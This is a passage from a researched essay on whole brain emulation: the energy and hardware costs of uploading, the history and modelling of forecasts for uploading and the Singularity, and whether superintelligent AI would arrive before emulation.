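An upload might not get the full benefit, because the estimate covers only arithmetic. Ho and colleagues report that fetching one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so fetching a 16-bit number uses about 500 times as much energy as doing a calculation with it.

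This is a good reason to build different machines. Neuromorphic chips keep synapses close to the circuits that use them. Ho and colleagues excluded designs that compute within memory from their estimate. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on about 70 milliwatts. A human brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill about 660,000 of these chips, which would draw 46 kilowatts, about 1/300 of the power the H100s would need. But TrueNorth's synapses were crude and couldn't learn. Intel's more flexible Hala Point has 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts, so a human brain would need about 1,300 of them and 3.5 megawatts. Chips that can do what an upload needs may therefore lose much of TrueNorth's advantage.

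The ultimate limit for ordinary computing comes from a principle published by the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the limit at 300 kelvin (27 °C) as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules each.

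To apply this to an upload, take the arithmetic that 5,000 H100s can do, 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Suppose each operation erases 500 bits, about the number of transistors that the leanest 16-bit circuit would switch:

6.7 × 10¹⁷ × 500 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1 watt

Reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, according to Ho and colleagues, so a realistic lower limit is 10 to 100 watts per person. Physics seems to allow uploads about as efficient as brains, but not much more efficient. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy, especially if they ran slowly, but nobody has built one large enough to be useful for uploading.

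### The technology the early writers were counting on

Early writers expected uploads to need far less. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined people about 7 mm tall, living 260 times faster than humans and using 16 watts each. Small bodies can move faster, so a body 260 times shorter than a human's could keep up with a brain running 260 times faster. A single high-rise with enough power and cooling could provide roomy homes for billions of these people. Running 8.2 billion of them would take 131 gigawatts, over four times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

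Hanson's uploads would use about 230 million times less energy per hour of experience than an upload running on H100s. This is partly because he assumed a brain needs only 10¹⁵ instructions per second, about 670 times fewer than the detailed model. The remaining factor of 340,000 comes from the hardware, because he assumed computers with moving parts the size of molecules, as the engineer K. Eric Drexler had described in *Nanosystems* (1992).

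Those numbers are consistent with the laws of physics. At 16 watts, each instruction would have about 21,000 times the energy that Landauer's principle requires to erase one bit. But building such a brain would take extraordinary engineering. A brain shrunk by a factor of 260 in each direction has a volume of about 0.07 cubic millimetres. Storing Hanson's 10¹⁵ bits in it would leave a cube about 4 nanometres wide for each bit, before making room for processors.

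No one has built such a computer, or the general-purpose molecular factory that was supposed to make it. Researchers can position single atoms, and in 2016 a group in Delft used this to store a kilobyte, but the memory was slow and had to be kept very cold. Ordinary chips have kept improving, but on an H100 the transistors are about 100 nanometres apart. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The early writers may still be right about what is possible, but they were wrong to assume that molecular nanotechnology would be ready when it was needed for uploading.

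In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) went much further and proposed using a star's entire output for computing. Nested shells of solar-powered computers would surround the star, and the outer shells would run on waste heat from the inner ones. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* reports that Bradbury thought people could build one by 2250, using most of the silicon in Venus. The structure would have over a million times the thought capacity of the more than six billion people then alive.

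The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for three billion times the present population even at 14 megawatts each, so energy is scarce for uploads only while they stay on Earth. The difficulty is building a structure around the Sun to use that energy. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Matrioshka Brain* that this would take more resources than are currently available. Light would take about 17 minutes to cross a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit. That delay would badly slow a single mind spread across the shell, but billions of separate people could each live in one small part.

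### Storing, slowing and shrinking people

If computers stay expensive, the cheapest way to keep an upload is to store it without running it. Magnetic tape costs about $5 per terabyte, so storing one person's 3.5 petabytes would cost around $17,500. Storing everyone would cost a little over a year of world output and take about 1,800 times the world's present storage. Society would still have to pay for the scans, unless it kept the preserved brains instead. At the current low-end price of $45,000, preserving everyone who dies would cost $2.8 trillion a year, or 2.3% of world output. Preservation is the only plan for the whole population that looks remotely affordable now, but nobody knows whether memories survive it.

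A stored person wouldn't suffer or notice the wait, but they would have no life in the meantime. They would depend entirely on strangers to maintain the tapes, remember how to read them and eventually want to run the mind stored on them.

Uploads could instead take turns. If 1,000 people shared a machine, each could live for one day every 2.7 years, and the chips would use about six times as much energy as the world does. With the chips that existed in early 2026, 11 million people would have to share each machine, and each person would get about eight milliseconds a day, or four minutes in 80 years. People on the same shift could have a normal social life together, but each time they woke, others would have made years of decisions without them.

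Running everyone slowly on the same chips would save electricity but no hardware, because a slow upload still has to keep its synapses in memory. Lower voltages make chips slower and more efficient. The energy used in a chip's wires rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut it about twelvefold. An upload running at a tenth of normal speed would feel normal to itself, but an hour's conversation with a biological friend would seem to last six minutes. Hanson points out that interest rates seem lower to fast uploads, so slow uploads would see their savings grow quickly.

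Engineers might also save memory by storing a single copy of what all brains have in common. If 90% of the synapse data were the same in everyone, a machine running 100 people would need room for about 11 brains instead of 100. If only half were the same, it would need room for about 50. The lower saving seems more realistic, given how much the wiring varies even between worms. Engineers might be tempted to round small differences down to zero, which could erase the oddities that made a person who they were. A fault in the shared data would also affect everyone at once.

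The largest savings would come from training a smaller neural network to behave like the emulation. If a person fitted into one terabyte, 13 H100s could hold them, and running all eight billion people would take a little under four times the world's energy use. But a terabyte provides only one bit for every 21 synapses, so this would work only if nearly all the information in the wiring were redundant. Training would also be expensive, because running the full emulation for a year to produce examples would cost $350 million per person at $2 per chip-hour. The emulated person would have to live through that year and might be deleted afterwards.

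Compression may also mean that the person doesn't survive. A network trained only to match someone's behaviour would be a simulation, so Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious wouldn't apply to it. It might also copy the person's behaviour well for a few minutes but miss how they would change over ten years.

### The extra cost of superintelligence

All these figures are for people of ordinary human ability. Raising everyone above that level would multiply the energy needed. In this table, energy rises in proportion to the number of synapses, the number of copies or the speed:

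| What each person gets | On H100s (watts) | At the central limit for present chips (watts) | At the brain's efficiency (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upload at human speed | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| A brain with ten times as many synapses | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| A team of 100 copies | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| A mind running 1,000 times faster | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

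Even if uploads were as energy-efficient as brains, giving everyone a team of 100 copies would take about 80% of the energy the world uses now. Running everyone at the thousandfold speed Moravec imagined would take eight times the world's energy use, and today's chips couldn't run a brain that fast at any price.

Redesigning minds would add research costs. Detecting one small improvement would take 800 one-day trials, which would cost about $150 million at five times normal speed. Researchers would pay this only once if the same change worked in every brain, but if they had to adjust it for each person, giving everyone that one improvement would cost about 10,000 years of world output.

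Enhancing some people would also leave less power to run others. At the brain's efficiency, the 164 gigawatts that could run all 8.2 billion people would give only 82 million of them a team of 100 copies.

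## When did people expect uploading, and what do forecasts say now?

Current forecasts for the first emulation of a human brain mostly fall between the 2040s and the 2120s. The dates that circulated among transhumanists around 2000 were much earlier, but most were for the Singularity or human-level AI, which people expected to make uploading possible soon afterwards.

### Early dates

In 1966, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Worley reported that Singularitarians' answers all fell between "now" and about 2030. The earliest predictions of a sudden take-off were for 2005 to 2010. Most Singularitarians agreed that if it had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. That makes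 a missed date hard to learn from, because supporters could blame a catastrophe instead of the forecast.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set an even earlier target of finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date". It was his estimate of the deadline for building the AI before nanotechnology arrived, which he feared would lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. He soon marked much of the plan as obsolete.

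In his best-known forecast, Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by about 2038. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's power by 2030.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for uploading and put the Singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected tiny robots to copy memories and personality from a living brain in the early 2040s.

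*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises the arithmetic behind Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts. He estimated modelling every part of the brain's circuitry would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, close to the 2025 estimate for a detailed emulation. But he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough, because simpler models of each brain region could perform the same functions. That thousandfold reduction is more useful for building an AI than for copying a particular person.

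Later forecasters tried to include more than computing power. The most explicit attempt came from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, who turned several uncertain trends into a probability. The table lists the main forecasts in order:

| Who | Made in | Event | Date | Type and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1966 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Prediction from judgement |
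| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | About 2038 | Prediction from computing trends |
| Vinge | 1993 | Singularity | 2005–2030 | Prediction from computing trends |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Self-improving AI | 2005–2010 | Target, set by fear of nanotechnology |
| Worley | Early 2000s | Singularity | By about 2030 | Summary of Singularitarians' predictions |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Uploading | Late 2030s | Prediction from exponential trends |
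| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human emulation, if modelling ion channels is enough | Before 2050 | Conditional forecast from computing trends |
| Markram | 2009 | Simulated human brain | By 2019 | Claim about what was possible |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 50% by 2064 | Statistical model with guessed inputs |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Uploading | Early 2040s | Prediction from exponential trends |
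| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Human emulation | About 2125 | Median of neuroscientists' predictions |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 2025 | Emulation can revive people already preserved | No date (62% chance) | Mean of practitioners' estimates |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Prediction from interviews and trends |

### How the roadmap dated emulation

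In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and processing emulating a brain at each level of detail would need, then asked when computers would meet those needs if past trends continued. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years. Processing per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

| What the model includes | Enough memory | Enough processing (supercomputer trend) | Enough processing (ordinary computer trend) |
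|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and changing synapses | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Ion channels and voltages | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Small molecules | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 2034 | 2048 | 2093 |

The roadmap presents all of these as dates for a $1 million computer. But the supercomputer dates appear to start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million, so they are better read as dates for the world's largest computers.

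A project that spent $1 billion on ordinary computers could have enough processing power around 2049 instead of 2068. That fits the roadmap's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating ion channels and voltages is enough. These dates cover only the computers. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the steps specific to emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and working out what neurons do from images, were the hardest to forecast. Few researchers worked on them, and no mass market was driving their development.

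### Turning trends into a probability

Sandberg's 2014 model added scanning and neuroscience. It used the Monte Carlo method, which means running a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counting the results. Each of the 100,000 runs had five steps:

1. Choose a level of detail, usually close to ion channels and voltages. This sets the computing power needed.
2. Choose a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion.
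3. Fit a curve to a random sample of past computer prices, with progress eventually levelling off. Find the year in which the budget buys enough power.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 for large-scale scanning research to begin, and add the time it takes to succeed, typically about ten years.
5. From the same starting year, choose how long neuroscientists take to learn to turn a scan into a working model. This range is much wider.

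Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

A run in which hardware is ready in 2048, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2066 gives a date of 2066, because uploading needs all three. This requirement makes early dates much less likely. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready would be only 12.5%.

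Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. But in 20% of all runs, computers never became good enough. Including those runs, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. These estimates assume that neuroscientists can eventually work out how to interpret the scans.

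The results depend heavily on the price curve. With an older set of computer prices, the median was earlier, at 2059, but 51% of runs failed, so the overall chance of emulation never reached 50%. With a curve that never levels off, the median was 2115, because that curve fit the slow long-term trend but not the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg wrote that the alternatives don't change his conclusions drastically, which may be true of his general conclusions but not of the date, since the second curve makes the median 51 years later.

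On Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticized two assumptions in the version with the 2059 median. The first was that computing costs would soon stop falling forever, while artificial computing was still more expensive than natural brains. The second was that project budgets would never grow, which seemed to imply the end of economic growth. Both criticisms are fair, but they affect whether emulation ever arrives more than how soon. Removing the floor on costs made the median later, and at 3% growth a year a budget takes 78 years to grow tenfold.

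In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit the 2008 roadmap with a roughly 50% chance of emulation by 2064, but that figure comes from Sandberg's 2014 model. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting and people checked the facts, but that doesn't establish how the mistake arose. The error makes the figure look more authoritative than it is, because the roadmap drew on a workshop of invited experts, whereas Sandberg described his model's inputs as his own guesses and advised readers to take its predictions with "a great deal of salt".

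### Forecasts since 2024

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or young fish between 2029 and 2034 if funders invest about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would be as late as the late 2090s. These dates are for a generic emulation, so an upload of a particular person would presumably come later.

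A date in the late 2040s would require costs to fall much faster than they have so far. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, while a $20 billion map of the human brain would allow about 23 cents per neuron, more than 4,000 times less. Costs have historically halved roughly every five years, and at that rate a reduction this large would take about 60 years. An 84-fold gain in proofreading like PATHFINDER's, if it carried over fully to costs, would equal about 32 years of that trend. Schons expects AI to speed up laboratory work less, because chemistry and tissue handling limit how fast it can go.

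The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2024 were much more cautious. Their median dates for a 50% chance of emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For humans, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. They expected a worm emulation at about the time Schons hopes for a human one. Few of those invited responded, so the medians may not represent neuroscientists in general, but a slightly different sample would not easily explain such a large gap.

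McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 preservation practitioners to take part in their 2025 survey, and 22 responded. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would be technically able, at any point in the future, to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier. The averages were 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for repair of the preserved cells by tiny robots. Fourteen respondents expected emulation to become available first. Respondents were told to assume that humanity and the preservation organisations would last long enough, so 62% is higher than a client's real chance of revival.

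The practitioners did give dates for preservation. All those who answered saw at least an even chance that, by 2040, researchers would show that the aldehyde method can preserve traceable wiring throughout human brains. They disagreed far more about when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use on the basis of such indirect evidence:

| Expected approval | Respondents |
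|---|---|
| 2025–2040 | 3 |
| 2040–2060 | 2 |
| 2060–2100 | 5 |
| 2100–2200 | 2 |
| Never | 2 |
| Unsure | 8 |

### Which predictions held up?

Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky missed his target, and the predictions of a take-off between 2005 and 2010 failed. Markram's suggestion of a simulated human brain within a decade also failed. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave the Human Brain Project's missed goals as a reason not to expect emulation soon. Vinge's range and the Singularitarians' outer date of 2030 haven't expired, and recent progress in AI makes them look much more reasonable than they did ten years ago. Kurzweil's dates for uploading are also in the future, but the brain-scanning robots he expected in the 2020s have not appeared.

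Computers have improved quickly, though not as quickly as the most optimistic trend implied. The roadmap's supercomputer trend implied a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2019, but the first to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier, did so in 2022. By 2024 the trend implied a machine about twelve times as fast as El Capitan, the fastest that existed. The slower trend for ordinary computers proved too low. It implied about 1.1 billion operations per second per dollar in 2024, and El Capitan delivers nearly three billion if it cost $600 million. Moravec's forecast came true early by his own measure, since a $1,000 graphics card already exceeds the ten trillion operations per second that he thought a brain needed.

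The roadmap projected that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes of working memory by 2019, but ordinary memory chips still cost at least $3 per gigabyte, or $24 million for that amount. The delay in memory matters more than the delay in processing, because memory largely determines how many chips an emulation needs.

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain have also changed. The roadmap's model with ion channels required 10²² operations per second, about 700 times more than the detailed model in the 2025 report. On the slower computing trend, that gap would take 18 years to close, so a forecaster who predicted the trend correctly could still be off by that much because of the choice of neuron model.

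Imaging and recording have improved quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can now collect data from living neurons about a hundred times faster than in 2008. The best optical recordings now sample a million cells about 20 times per second. If this pace continued, researchers could record every neuron in a mouse 200 times per second by about 2050, and every neuron in a human by the mid-2070s. It probably won't continue that far, because light can't reach most of the neurons in a large brain.

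Understanding of neurons has advanced more slowly than early forecasts assumed. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They thought computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold the field back. Eighteen years later, missing data on neurons holds back even the emulation of a worm. Sandberg made a similar misjudgement in a later model, in which hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of runs and neuroscience in only 35%.

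Trends are also least useful for predicting progress in neuroscience. Sandberg pointed out that nobody can tell how long an open-ended scientific problem will take until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then the forecast is of little use. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of little apparent progress. Slow progress so far is therefore a good reason to doubt early dates, but it doesn't show that emulation will arrive late.

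### Hopes and expertise

The forecasters' backgrounds help explain why their dates differ so much. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil knew computers best and extrapolated from the technology that was improving fastest. Neuroscientists work on the problems where progress has been slow, and may underestimate what a well-funded engineering project could do. Neither group has a record of successful predictions about emulation, since nobody has emulated a brain.

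Many of the forecasters also had something to gain. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and has often said he hopes to live to benefit from radical life extension, so a date in the 2060s would probably have been too late for him. McKenzie and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that sell preservation, acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic. Schons is asking for investment in the research that the forecast depends on, but initially thought emulation was absurd and gives unusually wide error bars. Fear can also lead people to predict earlier dates, as Yudkowsky's deadline shows.

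These motives are a reason to prefer forecasts whose assumptions other people can check, though they don't make a forecast wrong. Schons's first date is the easiest to check. If nobody has a well-tested emulation of a fly or fish by 2034, the late 2040s will no longer be a credible date for emulating a human.

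## Would uploading or superintelligent AI come first?

Superintelligent AI will very probably come before uploading. AI models already complete software tasks that take human experts hours, while nobody has emulated a worm's 300 neurons. Around 2000, the order was much harder to predict, and transhumanists also disagreed about which order would be safer.

### The argument for uploads first

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that uploads might come first. It supposes that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever face, which was Hanson's impression after nine years of AI research. If so, computers would match the brain's computing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think.

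Uploading would require less understanding than building superintelligent AI. Hanson compared it to "porting" software, or moving it to a new kind of machine, which programmers can do if they know the language it was written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. Hanson thought a good enough model of these units should exist, because physics is local and brains keep working despite small disturbances. He acknowledged that such a model might be hard to find.

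Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years and still don't understand how its neurons communicate. Hanson was also wrong to assume that people would have to understand intelligence in order to build it. AI developers train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and the networks develop abilities that nobody programmed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a simple objective and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. Like uploading, training can produce intelligence that nobody understands, but it doesn't require slicing up a brain.

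Hanson also opposed delaying uploads, because computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay. The first uploads could then run faster and multiply more quickly, which would make the change more sudden and its benefits less equal. If AI comes first, something like that delay will happen anyway. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong forum user djbinder, cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Those chips could run about 5,000 uploads at once if they were used for nothing else.

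### The arguments for AI first

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if it kept advancing at its current rate, without help from the others. His guesses were 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, 2040 for uploading and 2060 for widespread uploading.

He wanted AI to arrive before the nanotechnological war he feared. He estimated that AI was only ten years behind nanotechnology and that more investment could speed it up, while uploading was 30 years behind and much harder to speed up. He thought enhancing living brains with tiny devices would also come too late, because devices that worked safely inside a skull would take longer to develop than weapons.

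Some transhumanists still preferred uploading, because they expected minds that began as humans to be nicer. Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as a baby human or a baby AI. But his main reply didn't depend on this. He judged an action by how it changed the chances of different futures:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each future × value of that future)

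Suppose working on AI gave a 50% chance of a good future and working on uploading gave only 10%, because nanotechnology would probably arrive first. Uploading would then be the better choice only if its good future were more than five times as valuable as AI's. In 2002 Yudkowsky told an advocate of uploading that it was such an improbable alternative to AI that he would otherwise have considered it a straw man.

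The reasoning is sound, but the deadline was wrong. Nanotechnological weapons never appeared, and uploading would now have to arrive before AI instead. Yudkowsky also expected AI to require brilliant design. He denied that it was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", but that is roughly how it was developed. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the formula for powerful AI, the right combination of data and raw computation, "incredibly simple".

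Leitl agreed that AI was easier to build than an upload but drew a different conclusion. In a May 2001 email discussion titled "Keeping AI at bay", Leitl argued that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so more and more computing power was going to waste. Leitl warned that if someone found a way to breed programs that used this spare power well, and released one onto the network, humans might soon lose control and die as a side effect. Uploads would take longer, because the brain has no clean design to copy and an emulator has to compute its activity in low-level detail. Leitl expected the first uploads to be many orders of magnitude less efficient than an AI on the same hardware.

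Leitl therefore wanted to hold AI back until people had uploaded and then become more efficient, to the point where no one could tell them apart from AIs. But Leitl called the plan "iffy", because the first people to upload might not wait for everyone else. Earlier in the discussion, Leitl had said it didn't matter what AIs wanted if they were powerful, grew exponentially and had their own agendas. Yudkowsky replied with links to his work on designing a friendly AI.

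Leitl was right about efficiency. By djbinder's estimate, the 20,000 H100s needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Breeding software is also closer to modern AI training than Yudkowsky's careful design was, although developers mostly adjust networks using calculus rather than evolution.

### Could work on uploading produce AI first?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned that research aimed at emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. An emulation needs a nearly complete account of how neurons work, while an AI developer can borrow just a few of the brain's methods. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of the book, notes that an AI built from only a few insights might be very unlike a human. People who work on emulation because they want humanlike minds could therefore speed up the development of AI that isn't humanlike.

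*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. One respondent mostly agreed, but thought that mapping whole brains would do more good than harm.

The danger that emulation research will hasten advanced AI seems small at present. Djbinder estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. That could change if training larger networks stopped working and developers went back to the brain for ideas.

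Even then, AI researchers disagreed about how promising emulation was. The reading group's summary describes a survey on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% included whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

### How far ahead is AI?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), when the institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks any model could complete with 80% success took experts about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

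The survey's median expert had expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so the 2030 forecast implies more than two years per doubling. A single new model had just doubled the record, which makes that pace look very slow. But these tests cover only software, and success there doesn't show that AI can do every job.

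The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

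The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the medians puts the overall chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Other forecasts vary much more. This table combines the panel's results with those that Sarma and colleagues collected for RAND:

| Source of forecast | What has to arrive | Central date |
|---|---|---|
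| Some leaders of AI companies, early 2026 | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI as the panel defined it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | AGI as the panel defined it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

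The two surveys of AI researchers' views are the same survey, and its answers differ by 69 years depending on the definition used. Even with the same definition, rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues found that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still disagree about whether current methods are enough, how quickly businesses will adopt AI, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

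Recent revisions to AGI forecasts have mostly been towards earlier dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that every tracked forecaster who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas nearly all revisions in 2025 were to later dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project also report slightly earlier dates.

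Emulation forecasts are later than nearly all of these. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075. But Schons's optimistic date for a generic emulation, the late 2040s, is just before the panel's median for AGI, so djbinder's claim of "essentially no overlap" is slightly too strong.

Uploads would most likely come first only if AI progress stalled for decades. A long stall would slow brain emulation too, since researchers rely on AI to trace neurons.

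### What AI could and couldn't speed up

An AI that could do the work of the best scientists would remove some of the largest costs of uploading. It would proofread a human brain map in place of people. It could also design experiments, write the simulation software and choose which measurements to make.

A superintelligent AI couldn't make a neuron mature overnight. Amodei argues that experiments and new equipment involve unavoidable delays, and that scientists need some minimum number of rounds of both to learn what nobody can deduce. AI can run many experiments at once, but it can't start the second round until it has the results of the first.

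Djbinder applied this reasoning to uploading, and estimated how long each step would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | What takes the time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons compute and change | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature | 3–12 months |
| Test the method on mice | Scan a brain, emulate it, compare its behaviour, fix mistakes and repeat | 2–4 months |
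| Scan a human brain | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks | 2–4 months |

The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. Djbinder's best case is about six months, which presumably allows some overlap, but more than a year is considered more realistic. The best case requires that two batches of neurons are enough, one to find the update rules and one to check them, and that everything works the first time.

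A project could save time by spending more. Scanning a brain in three months instead of a year would take four times as many microscopes, or about 64,000. At current prices they would cost $11 billion to $16 billion. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so the project would need new factories, which it could build while the neurons were growing.

Computer simulations of molecules might replace most of the neuron experiments. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, so a measurement that costs $30 to $100 with real neurons would cost $30,000 to $1 million to simulate. A simulation may reveal more than an experiment, and AI could find much cheaper ways to run it. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

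A superintelligence might also invent a better scanner, though djbinder doubts it. X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs an image from the way X-rays scatter, can show details smaller than 40 nm in preserved tissue without slicing it. So far researchers have used it only on samples tens of micrometres wide, and scanning a human brain at the present speed would take millions of years. Another method gives every neuron a genetic barcode and uses DNA sequencing to find which neurons connect, but it requires a virus to infect nearly every neuron in a living brain, and it misses much of the molecular detail.

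These are good reasons to doubt that uploading would follow AGI within weeks, but weaker reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could achieve it over several years, and djbinder admits not having examined ideas such as tiny robots very closely.

### One year or more than ten?

Amodei expects uploading to take much longer. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but thinks technical and social obstacles will probably delay it beyond those 5 to 10 years.

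The estimates differ partly because Djbinder and Amodei are answering different questions. Djbinder asks how quickly a superintelligence could do the job if it had the money and permission, while Amodei predicts what society will actually do. They also assume different levels of AI capability. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to imagine AIs staying only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, although they could become far more capable.

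The neuroscientists' median date for human emulation was 2125, about a century after they answered. If AI did that century of research in ten years, at Amodei's rate of progress, emulation would arrive at the end of his period. Schons's most optimistic date leaves only about 20 years of work, which AI could finish in two at the same rate.

Several years seems more likely than one year. Suppose each attempt at emulating a mouse took two months and had a one-in-three chance of working. The project would need three attempts on average, and those six months would already exceed the estimate in the table. Checking that an emulation stays sane and keeps learning would take longer still, since an emulation running at five times real speed needs about ten weeks to live through one year. A cautious team might also want to test the process on monkeys before killing a human volunteer.

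The procedure would then need approval. Amodei points out that regulators took nine months to approve the COVID-19 vaccines during an emergency, and he thinks they should have taken about two months. A procedure that destroys a healthy brain would presumably face more resistance.

AI could still bring uploading forward by decades. In his later essay, Amodei suspects that powerful AI is much less than five years away. He thinks uploading might take more than ten years after that, which would put it in the late 2030s at the earliest. If AGI arrives in 2050, the same delay would put uploading in the 2060s, still well before 2125. It is unclear whether anyone would want to use AI for this. Amodei now writes that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they also carry risks he finds "disquieting".

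### Would emulation be a safer road to superintelligence?

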